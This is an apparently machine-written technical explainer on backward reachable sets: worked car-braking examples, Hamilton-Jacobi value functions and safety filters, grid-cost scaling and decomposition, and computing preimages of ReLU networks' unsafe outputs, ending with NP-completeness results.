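# Backward reachable sets for neural networks and language models

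## What a backward reachable set is

In control engineering, a backward reachable set contains every state from which a system will end up in a chosen target. When the target is a set of failures, such as collisions, the backward reachable set contains the states that will lead to a failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, give the example of two aircraft en route. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires five miles of horizontal separation, so the target contains every arrangement in which the two aircraft are closer together than that. The backward reachable set contains the arrangements from which one pilot, flying as well as possible, cannot keep that distance if the other flies badly enough.

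### States, policies and preimages

The state of a system is the list of numbers that fixes its future, given the actions and disturbances still to come. For a car driving straight at a wall, two numbers will do: the distance to the wall $d$ and the speed $v$. The dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. A policy, or controller, $\pi$ picks the action in each state. It may be a neural network; here it is a foot on a brake pedal. Put the policy into the dynamics and the choice of action disappears, leaving $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t))$, or $f_\pi(x_t)$ for short. Engineers call a controller and its system, analysed together like this over time, a closed loop. The failure set $F$ contains the states that somebody has declared unsafe in advance, in this case every state with $d \le 0$. (A car that stops with its bumper just touching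 the wall therefore counts as a crash, which keeps the inequalities tidy.)

The preimage of a set $S$ under a function $f$, written $f^{-1}(S)$, contains all the inputs that $f$ maps into $S$. It exists even when $f$ has no inverse. For example, the ReLU function used in neural networks, $\max(0, x)$, maps every negative number to zero, so $x$ can't be recovered from an output of 0, but the preimage of 0 is still the set of all $x \le 0$. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) say that a key difficulty in propagating sets backward through a network is that a single output can come from an unbounded set of inputs.

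A multi-step backward reachable set is a preimage taken over and over:

$$B_0 = F, \qquad B_{k+1} = \{x : f_\pi(x) \in B_k\}.$$

Suppose the policy brakes at a steady 2.5 m/s² and time advances in one-second steps. In one step the car covers $v - 1.25$ metres and loses 2.5 m/s of speed. It therefore hits the wall within one step if $d \le v - 1.25$, which at 20 m/s means within 18.75 m. Substituting the next state into that inequality gives the two-step set, $d \le 2v - 5$, or 35 m at the same speed. As long as the car is still moving, the $k$-step set is $d \le kv - 1.25k^2$, which at 20 m/s gives 60 m at four steps, 75 m at six and 80 m at eight. The car stops after eight seconds, so the set at that speed stops growing. The school formula for stopping distance, $v^2/2a$, gives the same 80 m directly, but it works only because the car is so simple, while the recursion works for anything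 with a next state.

### One policy, or the best possible one

The 80 m distance depends on the policy. The brakes can slow the car at up to 5 m/s², so full braking from 20 m/s stops it in $20^2/(2 \cdot 5) = 40$ m. At that speed, no action avoids the wall if the car is less than 40 m away.

If the car starts 60 m from the wall, the gentle policy hits the wall at 10 m/s after four seconds. A driver who brakes hard from the start stops with 20 m to spare. So the state is savable but unsafe under the gentle policy.

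After about 2.3 seconds of gentle braking, the car is 20 m from the wall at 14 m/s, and full braking needs exactly 20 m to stop it. If it brakes gently any longer, the crash is unavoidable. A safety filter overrides a controller only when the next action would enter the unsafe set. It can use the unavoidable set, leaving the gentle policy alone for those 2.3 seconds and then braking fully, though in practice one would want a margin. An inspector deciding whether the gentle policy may run without a filter needs the 80 m figure instead.

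Robot planners call the unavoidable set the region of inevitable collision. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, works the same example with a unit mass and a unit force, gets a stopping distance of $v^2/2$, and points out that the region grows with the square of the speed. At zero speed, the region and the obstacle coincide. For the car here, the boundary is $d = v^2/10$, and $d - v^2/10$ is an example of a value function, a function of the state whose sign shows whether failure lies ahead.

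A still larger set contains every state from which some permitted sequence of actions leads to failure. If the car can also accelerate at 2 m/s², then at 20 m/s this set extends to 300 m over ten seconds. The set can be computed without knowing the policy, although it may seem too pessimistic to be useful. For this reason, *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) first computes the one-step version, then searches within it for states from which the policy itself leads to failure.

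Over the same ten-second horizon, the 40 m set lies inside the 80 m set, which lies inside the 300 m set. A start beyond 300 m is safe for those ten seconds under every permitted policy, including a malicious one. Beyond 40 m, at least one permitted policy is safe, but the installed policy may not be. For example, the installed policy is unsafe from 60 m, even though a safe policy exists.

### Sets and tubes

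Mitchell, in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, distinguishes a reach set, which concerns one exact time, from a reach tube, which concerns all times up to a horizon. The backward reachable set for $k$ steps contains the states from which the system is in the failure set after exactly $k$ steps. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which it enters the failure set at any time up to then. Safety questions are nearly always about the tube. The set and the tube hardly differ when the failure set is a thick wall, because in the equations a car that drives into the wall stays in it. They do differ when the failure set is a railway track, because a car that has crossed the track after four seconds is no longer in the failure set but may have been hit by a train at three seconds.

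For a fixed policy with no disturbances, the tube is the union of the sets, $B_0 \cup B_1 \cup \dots \cup B_k$. This no longer holds in general once someone can choose the action. For example, if the car (treated as a point) is moving at 20 m/s, 30 m from a track 2 m wide, and the driver can brake at up to 5 m/s², it cannot stop in time. With no braking it is on the track between 1.5 and 1.6 seconds from now, and with full braking between 2.0 and about 2.2 seconds. For any single instant, the driver can choose a level of braking, including none, that puts the car off the track at that instant, but no choice keeps it off the track throughout. The state is therefore in the unavoidable tube but in none of the unavoidable sets, and merging the sets would wrongly classify it as safe. Mitchell proves that, for failures no input can avoid, the union of the sets lies inside the tube and can be smaller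 than it.

The tube also depends on the horizon. The four-step tube for the gentle policy reaches 60 m, so it excludes a car at 70 m, even though that car hits the wall a little after five seconds.

### Disturbances: may and must

So far each state has had one successor per action. Suppose the road's grip varies, so that the same gentle pressure on the pedal gives a braking deceleration anywhere between 2 and 2.5 m/s². From 20 m/s the car needs between 80 and 100 m to stop. The car crashes in every possible future if it has less than 80 m left, and in only some of them if it has between 80 and 100 m.

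*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) defines both kinds of set using all the states that the system could occupy $t$ steps after starting from $x$. The state $x$ belongs to the must-reach set if all of those states are in the target, and to the may-reach set if any of them are. Reaching a goal requires the must-reach set, while avoiding a failure requires the may-reach set, because one bad outcome is enough to hurt someone.

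When a system has both a control input and a disturbance, the order in which they are chosen also matters. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023) count a state as unavoidably unsafe if for every input there is some disturbance that takes the system into the failure set. The controller commits to an input at the start of a time step, and the worst-case disturbance for that input acts during the step. Bansal and colleagues also let the disturbance respond to the controller's choice at every instant. They do this because one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for whatever the controller chose, and a guarantee has to cover it.

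### Outer and inner sets

Algebra gives the exact set for the car but not for most systems, so analysts use an approximation that can be wrong only in a known direction. An over-approximation, or outer set, contains the whole true set but may also include harmless states. An under-approximation, or inner set, lies entirely inside the true set but may miss part of it. A method is sound if its stated guarantee, here one of these two containments, always holds under its assumptions.

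In the dry-road example, the policy brakes at 2.5 m/s², so the true set is 80 m. An analyst who cannot work out the braking exactly might still prove that it always lies between 1.6 and 4 m/s². The lower bound gives an outer set of 125 m, and the upper bound gives an inner set of 50 m.

| Start, at 20 m/s | What happens | What the analyst can prove |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | stops in time | safe: outside the outer set |
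| 100 m | stops in time | nothing |
| 60 m | crashes | nothing |
| 45 m | crashes | unsafe: inside the inner set |

If every permitted start lies outside the outer set, the system is proven safe, because the outer set contains the true set. A start inside the outer set may be a real failure or a false alarm, and the outer set alone isn't enough to tell which. A start inside the inner set certainly fails, but lying outside the inner set doesn't prove that a start is safe, as the car at 60 m shows.

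The neural network methods work in a similar way. A linear relaxation encloses the network between linear upper and lower bounds. Rober and colleagues compute an outer set of states from which some action between the bounds leads to the target, and an inner set from which all of them do. These conditions have the same form as may and must, but the uncertainty has a different source. The band between 80 and 100 m comes from real variation in the road's grip, so further analysis will not shrink it. The band between 50 and 125 m comes from the analyst's ignorance, and better bounds will narrow it.

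An analyst can work backward over several steps by using each step's outer set as the target for the next. The result is still an outer set, because if one set contains another, its preimage contains the other's preimage. However, the excess also carries over, and Akinwande and colleagues warn that this method can produce excessively loose results. Getting a tight set is the hard part, because soundness alone is trivial: the whole state space is a sound outer set for every problem, and the empty set is a sound inner one. Even a tight, sound set is only guaranteed for the model used to compute it. If the real brakes fade to 1 m/s², the car needs 200 m to stop, so the start at 150 m was not safe.

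### Working forward, and testing

Forward reachability, the more common analysis, begins with a set of starting states, computes every state the system can reach from them, and checks whether any of those states are in the failure set. If the gentle car starts between 85 and 100 m from the wall at 20 m/s, it stops between 5 and 20 m from the wall, so those starts are safe. That calculation doesn't cover a start at 82 m, which would require another run. The backward calculation needs no starting set, and its 80 m result applies to every start at that speed. It does need a failure set, and must be redone if that set changes. Everett and colleagues therefore suggest choosing between the two methods based on which set is known in advance and how often each set changes.

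When the sets are exact and there is no choice of action, forward and backward reachability give the same answer. Mitchell shows that they can disagree about whether a safe input exists. In his example, a point moves right at unit speed and can steer up or down at up to unit speed, with a gap of 3 between the starting block and an obstacle. The forward tube contains each place that, for every choice of steering, some starting point reaches. If the starting block is 8 units tall and the obstacle is 4, the point can avoid the obstacle from every start, yet the forward tube overlaps the obstacle. If the heights are swapped, the point cannot avoid the obstacle from some starts, yet the forward tube misses it. The backward tube gives the right answer in both cases, but the forward tube doesn't because its definition allows a different starting point for each choice of steering, whereas a real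 driver starts somewhere and then steers.

Approximation can also make forward and backward analyses give different results. Rober and colleagues describe a robot that passes above or below an obstacle depending on where it starts. A forward analysis that must cover both routes with a single convex shape also covers the obstacle between them, so it cannot certify the robot as safe even though the robot never hits anything. Their backward analysis can certify it, because the starting states lie outside the obstacle's outer set.

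Numerical errors can grow quickly in a backward calculation. If a system halves every deviation at each step, a forward calculation also halves its errors, but a backward one doubles them, multiplying them by 1,024 over ten steps. In a real example from Mitchell, an electronic toggle circuit corrects itself so strongly that backward errors could grow by a factor of $e^{1000}$ within a brief simulation. One compromise is to combine forward and backward calculations. On a 20-step benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues run 15 steps forward from the starting states and 5 backward from the target, since a backward step usually takes more computation. For an avoidance property, the system is safe if no forward set overlaps the failure set and the last forward set doesn't overlap any of the backward sets.

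Testing requires much less than either. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification, the search for a single case in which the system breaks its specification. One simulated crash from 60 m shows that the gentle policy is unsafe there as conclusively as a proof would. But a tester who tries 50, 100 and 150 m and sees a crash only from 50 m can tell only that the edge of the danger zone is somewhere between 50 and 100 m. More runs would soon locate the edge more precisely in a system with two state variables, but not in one with hundreds. In both cases, a finite number of clean runs can't cover a continuous range of starts.

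### The same words for different sets

Wetzlinger and Althoff remark that the name "backward reachable set" covers many similar but different definitions, and the differences can reverse a conclusion. Rober and colleagues call the fixed-policy set a backprojection set and reserve "backreachable" for states from which some permitted action reaches the target. Akinwande and colleagues call the fixed-policy set a backward reachable set, and note that earlier work used the term differently. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the backward reachable tube as the states from which failure is inevitable under the worst disturbance, whatever the control. *Approximate Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for a Class of Two-Timescale Systems* (2025) defines it as the states from which the controller can guarantee reaching the target, so being inside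 the tube is desirable under that definition.

*Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) explains that "maximal" and "minimal" refer to the control's effect on the size of the set. The set is largest when the control is chosen to reach the target and smallest when it is chosen to avoid it. If the target is a set of failure states, the minimal set therefore contains the states from which failure is unavoidable.

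| What puts a state in the set | Car at 20 m/s | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Every permitted action leads to failure | 40 m | minimal backward reachable set; region of inevitable collision |
| The installed policy leads to failure | 80 m | backprojection set (Rober and colleagues); backward reachable set (Akinwande and colleagues) |
| Some permitted action leads to failure | 300 m in ten seconds | backreachable set (Rober and colleagues); maximal backward reachable set |

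Roboticists also have a term for single states. *Inevitable collision states* defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs no matter what trajectory the system follows. Some papers instead use the viability kernel of a region, which contains the states from which some input keeps the system inside that region for the whole interval. If the region is everything outside the failure set and there are no disturbances, the kernel is the complement of the unavoidable tube. For the car at 20 m/s, that means every distance beyond 40 m.

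## Computing the set on a grid with Hamilton–Jacobi equations

For the car, the formula $d - v^2/10$ gave the unavoidable set. Most systems have no such formula, so the classical method computes the same kind of function numerically, on a grid of points over the state space. The method is named after the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which this function satisfies. It can handle nonlinear dynamics, a disturbance that works against the controller, and sets of any shape, but it requires too much computation when the state has more than a handful of variables.

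### From a yes-or-no question to a value

The first step is to describe the failure set by a function $\ell(x)$ that is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside it. The usual choice is the signed distance to the edge of the set. For the car and the wall, $\ell$ is $d$.

The second step is to ask how low $\ell$ gets when the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. Bansal and colleagues describe this as turning a game of kind, which a player wins or loses, into a game of degree, which has a score. The score is the value function:

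$$V(x,t) = \inf_{\gamma}\,\sup_{u(\cdot)}\,\min_{t \le s \le 0} \ell(x(s)).$$

Time ends at zero, so $t = -10$ means that ten seconds remain. The controller chooses the whole sequence of actions $u(\cdot)$ to make the lowest value of $\ell$ as high as possible. The disturbance responds to those actions according to a rule $\gamma$, chosen to make that value as low as possible. The rule may use the controller's current action but not its future ones.

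If $V(x,t) \le 0$, the disturbance can force a failure at some time within the horizon, so $x$ is in the backward reachable tube. If $V(x,t) > 0$, the controller can prevent failure, and $V$ is the safety margin. The disturbance can also represent an uncertain parameter, such as road grip. However, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) point out in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* that this lets the parameter jump from instant to instant, which may be far too pessimistic if the parameter is actually constant.

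In discrete time, the value can be computed by a short recursion, because the worst moment of any trajectory is either now or later:

$$V_0(x) = \ell(x), \qquad V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u \min_w V_k\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $w$ is the disturbance and $V_k$ is the value with $k$ steps to go. Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s and its brakes can reduce its speed by 5 m/s in each one-second step. The best action is always full braking, which carries the car 17.5 m in the first second, then 12.5, 7.5 and 2.5 m. The value is therefore $d - 17.5$ with one step to go, $d - 30$ with two, $d - 37.5$ with three and $d - 40$ with four. A fifth step doesn't change the value because the car has stopped. The tube at 20 m/s therefore ends at 40 m, as before.

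Once $V_{k+1} = V_k$ everywhere, the value no longer depends on the horizon. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) starts from this fixed-point form, without a disturbance, in work on robot arms.

### The equation in continuous time

As the time step shrinks to zero, the recursion becomes a variational inequality:

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H(x, \nabla V),\ \ \ell(x) - V\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,0) = \ell(x).$$

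The condition on the right is the terminal condition: with no time left, the lowest $\ell$ is the present one. The gradient $\nabla V$ lists how fast the value changes as each state variable changes. The function $H$, called the Hamiltonian, is

$$H(x,p) = \max_u \min_w\ p \cdot f(x,u,w),$$

where $f$ now gives the velocity of the state rather than the next state. With $p = \nabla V$, the product $p \cdot f$ is the rate at which the value changes because the state is moving. The Hamiltonian is that rate when both sides make their best choice for the next instant.

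The outer minimum means that neither term may be negative and at least one must be zero. The second term keeps $V$ from exceeding $\ell$, since the lowest distance can't be more than the present distance. Where $V$ is below $\ell$, the lowest distance is still to come, so the first term must be zero, which means the value stays constant along the trajectory under best play. Where $V$ equals $\ell$, the present distance is the lowest, as it is for a car rolling away from the wall.

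We can check the equation on the car. With $\tau = -t$ seconds left and the car still moving, full braking gives $V = d - v\tau + 2.5\tau^2$. Its time derivative is $\partial V/\partial t = v - 5\tau$. The gradient is 1 in the direction of $d$ and $-\tau$ in the direction of $v$, so braking at rate $u$ changes the value at the rate $-v + \tau u$. This rate is largest at $u = 5$, where it equals $-v + 5\tau$. Adding the time derivative gives zero, as the equation requires.

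Without the $\ell(x) - V$ term, the equation gives the set for one exact time instead of the tube. Mitchell and colleagues get the tube by letting the disturbance freeze the system at any moment, including the moment of failure. This replaces $H$ by $\min\{0, H\}$, so the value cannot rise as the horizon grows. Solvers can get the same effect by keeping the smaller of the old and new values at every grid point after each time step, as Weekly and Bayen (2026) do in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*.

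Even when $f$ and $\ell$ are smooth, $V$ usually has kinks, for example where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. It has no gradient there, so the equation has no solution in the ordinary sense. The value of the game is instead the equation's unique viscosity solution, a weaker kind of solution that allows kinks. The numerical schemes estimate gradients from neighbouring grid points using methods that can handle kinks, add a little artificial smoothing for stability, and keep the time steps short. Weekly and Bayen limit each step so that no influence travels more than three quarters of a grid cell.

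### Two aircraft

The standard test problem is a pursuit game between two aircraft at the same altitude. One, the evader, wants to keep its distance. The other, the pursuer, plays the part of the disturbance and tries to get too close. Each flies at a fixed speed and can only choose how fast to turn. Two positions and two headings make six numbers, but only the relative arrangement matters. Mitchell and colleagues therefore fix the evader at the origin, facing along the first axis, and record where the pursuer is ($x_1$ ahead, $x_2$ to the left) and its relative heading $\psi$. If both fly at speed $v$, with turn rates $a$ for the evader and $b$ for the pursuer, the equations are

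$$\dot x_1 = -v + v\cos\psi + a x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = v\sin\psi - a x_1, \qquad \dot\psi = b - a.$$

The first two equations contain terms with $a$ because the axes turn with the evader. In the usual benchmark, both craft move at 5 m/s, turn at up to 1 radian per second, and collide if they come within 5 m of each other. The failure set is a disc of radius 5 m at every relative heading, so it is a cylinder in the three-dimensional state space.

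The tube is the cylinder with a bulge that changes with the relative heading. The bulge reaches well ahead of the evader but hardly at all behind it, since the evader always moves forward. At $\psi = 0$ there is no bulge, because the two craft have the same speed and heading, and the evader can keep their separation constant by copying every turn the pursuer makes. When the craft approach head-on, they close at 10 m/s, and the evader has to start turning much earlier.

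A pilot can use this set to check whether the other aircraft is close enough to be dangerous, given its heading, and to choose which way to turn. The evader's turn rate $a$ appears in the Hamiltonian only in the term $a(p_1 x_2 - p_2 x_1 - p_3)$, where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the components of $\nabla V$. The best choice is therefore a full left turn when the bracket is positive and a full right turn when it is negative. On the boundary of the set, that turn only just avoids the collision. Some older methods compute the shortest time in which the pursuer can force a collision. That function is constant outside the set, so a pilot who is still safe can't use it to choose a turn.

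Mitchell and colleagues also tested the method on recorded air traffic. They took about 1,600 cases from the control centre for northern California and Nevada, and treated each pair of aircraft as two games, with each aircraft as the pursuer in turn. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms, which is few for a calculation that assumes the other pilot is trying to cause a collision. In one conflict, between a flight arriving in San Francisco and another bound for Los Angeles, the controller told the first aircraft to descend. The two-dimensional model doesn't include changes in altitude, so a collision that it classifies as unavoidable may still be avoidable by climbing or descending.

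### How far to trust the boundary

The two-aircraft game is useful for checking solvers because, for identical vehicles, game theory gives exact points on the boundary. Mitchell and colleagues compared their grid solution with about 240,000 of these points. The average error was under 3% of a grid cell, and the largest was about one cell. Because $V$ varies continuously, the method can locate the boundary between grid points by interpolating where $V$ is zero.

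The numerical error can have either sign. The exact solution of the equation is the exact tube, but the schemes are designed for accuracy and do not guarantee an outer set, so the computed tube may leave out a thin layer of unsafe states. Mitchell and colleagues mention algorithms from viability theory that do guarantee an outer or inner set, but these resolve the boundary no more finely than the grid. Rounding adds a smaller error. Weekly and Bayen found that 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic could disagree on up to 0.1% of the tube's cells in four dimensions, and they recommend treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain.

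The step from "$V \le 0$" to "the disturbance can force a failure" relies on a level-set theorem. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that published versions of this theorem omit conditions they need. The 2005 version by Mitchell and colleagues omits the condition that, for each state and control, the velocities the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its members.

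Their counterexample is a point that moves upward at unit speed towards a single-point obstacle directly above it. The controller can push sideways at any speed up to 1, while the disturbance must push left or right at exactly 1. The value at the start is 0, so the old theorem counts the start as unsafe. But the controller can wait until the disturbance moves the point off the vertical line through the obstacle, as it eventually must, and then push in the same direction at full speed so that the disturbance can't bring the point back.

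The other error can occur in versions of the theorem that let the controller's goal include its boundary. A value of exactly zero can then indicate that the controller can reach the goal even when the disturbance can prevent it. Hirsch and colleagues require goals to be open sets, which exclude their boundaries, and obstacles to be closed sets, which include them.

They write that practitioners need not be immediately concerned, and the details support this. Both errors affect only states where $V$ is exactly zero, normally a surface with no thickness, while the numerical error can be a whole grid cell. For obstacle avoidance, the half of the theorem that matters most for safety says that the controller can stay out if $V > 0$, and this half doesn't depend on the convexity condition. The condition also holds automatically when the disturbance enters the equations linearly and has a convex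 range. The pursuer's turn rate meets both requirements, so the aircraft result stands.

### From value function to safety filter

Once $V$ is known, a safety filter can use it to override the ordinary controller when the value gets close to zero. The filter then applies the action that maximises $\min_w \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,w)$, which is the maximising action in the Hamiltonian. Engineers call this filter least restrictive because, with an exact $V$, it never blocks an action after which the system can still stay safe. The horizon should be long enough that $V$ has stopped changing, since otherwise a positive value guarantees safety only over that horizon.

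The car example shows why the filter needs a margin. Under full braking, $V = d - v^2/10$ stays constant, but under gentle braking at 2.5 m/s² it falls at a rate of $v/2$, which is 7 m per second at 14 m/s. A filter that checks the car ten times a second could find a value of 0.5 m at one check, allow gentle braking, and find a value of −0.2 m at the next, when even full braking can't stop the car in time. It should step in when the value falls to about 0.7 m, plus an allowance for errors in the grid and the model. Tabbara and colleagues use the same kind of rule with a learned value. Their filter accepts a proposed action only if its estimated value is at least a positive margin $\epsilon$.

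Bansal and colleagues describe a filter of this type on a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, that learned to fly by trial and error while in the air. The filter let the learning algorithm act freely until the computed set required an intervention. It also intervened when the drone's observed motion reduced confidence in the model used to compute the set. This second trigger mattered because the safety analysis treated the drone as a simple point mass. The quadrotor learned without crashing, and it backed away when the experimenters introduced a strong external disturbance.

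Until recently, most engineers computed the set once, in minutes or hours, and then used it as a fixed table. Weekly and Bayen's solver computes the two-aircraft tube in 9 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, with 51 grid points per axis. At that speed, a robot's filter could recompute the set when the wind or friction changes. Weekly and Bayen have not yet compared such a filter with a precomputed one on the same robot, which they call the most direct test of their idea.

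### The cost of another dimension

The grid needs a value at every combination of coordinates, so each extra state variable multiplies its size. The table assumes 100 points per axis and 4 bytes per value. The times assume about ten million grid points per second, roughly what Weekly and Bayen achieve on the two-aircraft game with 101 points per axis. Actual times would be longer, because each point takes more work in higher dimensions and the larger grids would not fit in the card's memory.

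| State variables | Grid values | Memory | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10^6$ | 4 megabytes | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | 4 terabytes | 28 hours |
| 10 | $10^{20}$ | 400 million terabytes | 300,000 years |

Even a coarse grid with 10 points per axis needs $10^{10}$ values in ten dimensions, and it can miss a narrow obstacle. Halving the spacing in three dimensions requires eight times as many points and about twice as many time steps. In Weekly and Bayen's tests, the computation took about eleven times as long with 101 points per axis as with 51.

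In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues considered problems in one to three dimensions comfortable and those in four or five slow but feasible. Faster hardware has since made small problems very quick to solve, but that limit has not moved far. Weekly and Bayen solve a four-dimensional pursuit game in 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis, but 51 points per axis takes 0.22 seconds, which is too slow for a control loop that runs 30 times a second. Above four dimensions, they recommend neural solvers of the same equation or splitting the system into parts.

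### Splitting a system into parts

Some systems consist of smaller ones that hardly interact. For example, the state of a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer is its east–west position, its north–south position and its heading. The heading affects both positions, but neither position affects the other or the heading. The car therefore splits into two subsystems, one with the east–west position and the heading, the other with the north–south position and the heading. Both have the same steering input. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* calls such parts self-contained subsystems.

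If the failure set is a square box, the car is inside only when both its east–west and north–south positions are in range, so it can avoid the box at a given instant by being out of range in either direction. Any steering that achieves this in one of the two-dimensional calculations also works for the whole car. The unavoidable set is therefore exactly the overlap of the two smaller sets, each extended along its missing axis. With 251 points per axis, the direct calculation took about 80 minutes and the split one about 30 seconds, and the results were indistinguishable. The same approach reduces a six-dimensional quadrotor model to two four-dimensional problems, which require $2 \times 10^8$ values at 100 points per axis instead of $10^{12}$.

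The split can fail when the car must avoid two things at once. Consider a car with a turning radius of 10 m, heading north-east into the corner of a walled yard, 10 m from both the north wall and the east wall. A hard left turn takes it only 2.9 m further east, so it misses the east wall. A hard right turn misses the north wall in the same way. Each two-dimensional calculation therefore finds an escape. But the left turn also carries the car 17.1 m north before it is heading west, so it hits the north wall, and the right turn likewise hits the east wall, so the car will crash whichever way it turns.

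Joining the two smaller sets misses this state, so the result is an inner set, which is the wrong kind for proving safety. He, Mariappan and colleagues (2025) call this the leaking corner issue in *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* and trace it to inconsistent controls. *Synthesizing Control Lyapunov-Value Functions for High-Dimensional Systems Using System Decomposition* (2024) gives the same reason in general terms: if two subsystems need conflicting values of a shared control, their separate trajectories don't combine into a trajectory of the whole system.

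Even with the box, overlapping the two tubes would count a collision for a car that is in the east–west range at one moment and in the north–south range at another but never enters the box. The calculation has to overlap the sets at each instant and then merge the results. For unavoidable failures, the merged sets can miss part of the tube, as they did at the railway track.

A shared disturbance, such as a gust of wind, is less dangerous when the target is a box. The two calculations may use different directions for the same gust, but this can only enlarge the computed unavoidable set, so the result is an outer set.

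When a system doesn't split neatly into subsystems, an analyst can leave out a state variable and treat it as a disturbance. Mitchell and Tomlin compute low-dimensional projections of a set in this way. The result is again an outer set, but it can be much larger than the true set. If the analyst treats the braking car's speed as a disturbance that can take any value from 0 to 20 m/s at every instant, the worst case is a car that never slows down. The unsafe distance is then 80 m after four seconds and 200 m after ten, whereas the true distance is 40 m.

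All these techniques still need equations for the dynamics and a formula for $\ell$. Tabbara and colleagues give examples of failures that are hard to describe with a fixed distance formula, such as a robot arm spilling a liquid or putting something heavy on a fragile surface.

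## Finding the inputs that give a neural network's unsafe outputs

The task here is to find the preimage of a neural network's unsafe outputs, which is the set of all inputs that produce them. Someone has already specified which outputs are unsafe, and the network runs only once, so time plays no part yet. A trained network is a formula whose weights are all known, but most networks have too many inputs to evaluate on a grid, since even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784. However, the formula has a structure that most nonlinear systems lack, which makes it possible to use flat-sided shapes instead of grid points.

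### Why the exact set is a union of polytopes

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies $\max(0, z)$ to each resulting number $z$. A neuron is on if its $z$ is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on. For a fixed pattern, each neuron that is on outputs its $z$ and the rest output 0, so the whole network is a single linear function plus a constant.

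The inputs with a given pattern are those that satisfy one linear inequality per neuron. If linear inequalities also define the failure set, and the inputs have a limited range, as they usually do, then the unsafe inputs with that pattern form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. The preimage is the union of these polytopes over all patterns.

A network with two neurons is enough to show most of what follows:

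$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and any output of at least 0.5 counts as a failure. Since the two neurons are never on together, $f$ is $|x_1 - x_2|$. The unsafe inputs form two triangles in opposite corners of the unit square. One has vertices at (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the other is its mirror image across the line $x_1 = x_2$. Each has an area of 0.125, so the true set has an area of 0.25.

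*The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) describes an algorithm that finds such a set by working backward one layer at a time. For the linear part of a layer, if the output $y = Wx + b$ must satisfy $Cy \le d$, then the input must satisfy $CWx \le d - Cb$, even if the matrix $W$ has no inverse. The ReLU part requires a separate case for each combination of neurons being on or off, which gives four cases in the example. If both neurons are off, the output is 0, which is safe. Both can't be on, because $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ can't both be positive. The other two cases give the two triangles.

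With $n$ neurons there are up to $2^n$ cases. Two layers of ten neurons allow about a million, and six layers of 100 allow more than $10^{180}$. Most are usually empty, as Forets and Schilling noticed in networks with wide layers, but the algorithm still has to find out which. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an exact method by Matoba and Fleuret on a network that assigns a vehicle's position to one of four parking lots and has two hidden layers of ten neurons. The preimages had only 13 polytopes on average, but computing each preimage took about 53 minutes.

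For a small enough network, the exact set can show how the network behaves far from its training data. Forets and Schilling trained a network with six hidden neurons to imitate the parabola $x^2/20$, using 100 points between −20 and 20. They then computed which inputs give an output between 100 and 105. The parabola reaches these values at about 45 and −45, but the network reaches them between 68 and 72 and between −81 and −77, where a tester would have no particular reason to look. They also found that the preimage of all outputs of zero or less is empty, which proves that the network's output is always positive.

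### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether any unsafe input exists is easier than finding all of them, but it is still hard in the worst case. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) considers networks with ReLU or other piecewise linear activations, and proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies one list of linear inequalities while its output satisfies another. This means that a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. No fast algorithm for the problem is known, and finding one would give a fast algorithm for every other problem with such certificates.

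Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is in NP by using the activation pattern as the certificate, which takes one bit per ReLU neuron. For a fixed pattern, the problem becomes a linear program, which means satisfying a list of linear inequalities, and this can be done in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues, who first claimed the result in 2017, used the unsafe input itself as the certificate, since anyone can run the network on it. But an input consists of real numbers, and they had not shown that some unsafe input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. That limit on digits follows from the linear program. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, because if that number stays below a fixed limit, the whole problem takes only polynomial time, even with many inputs.

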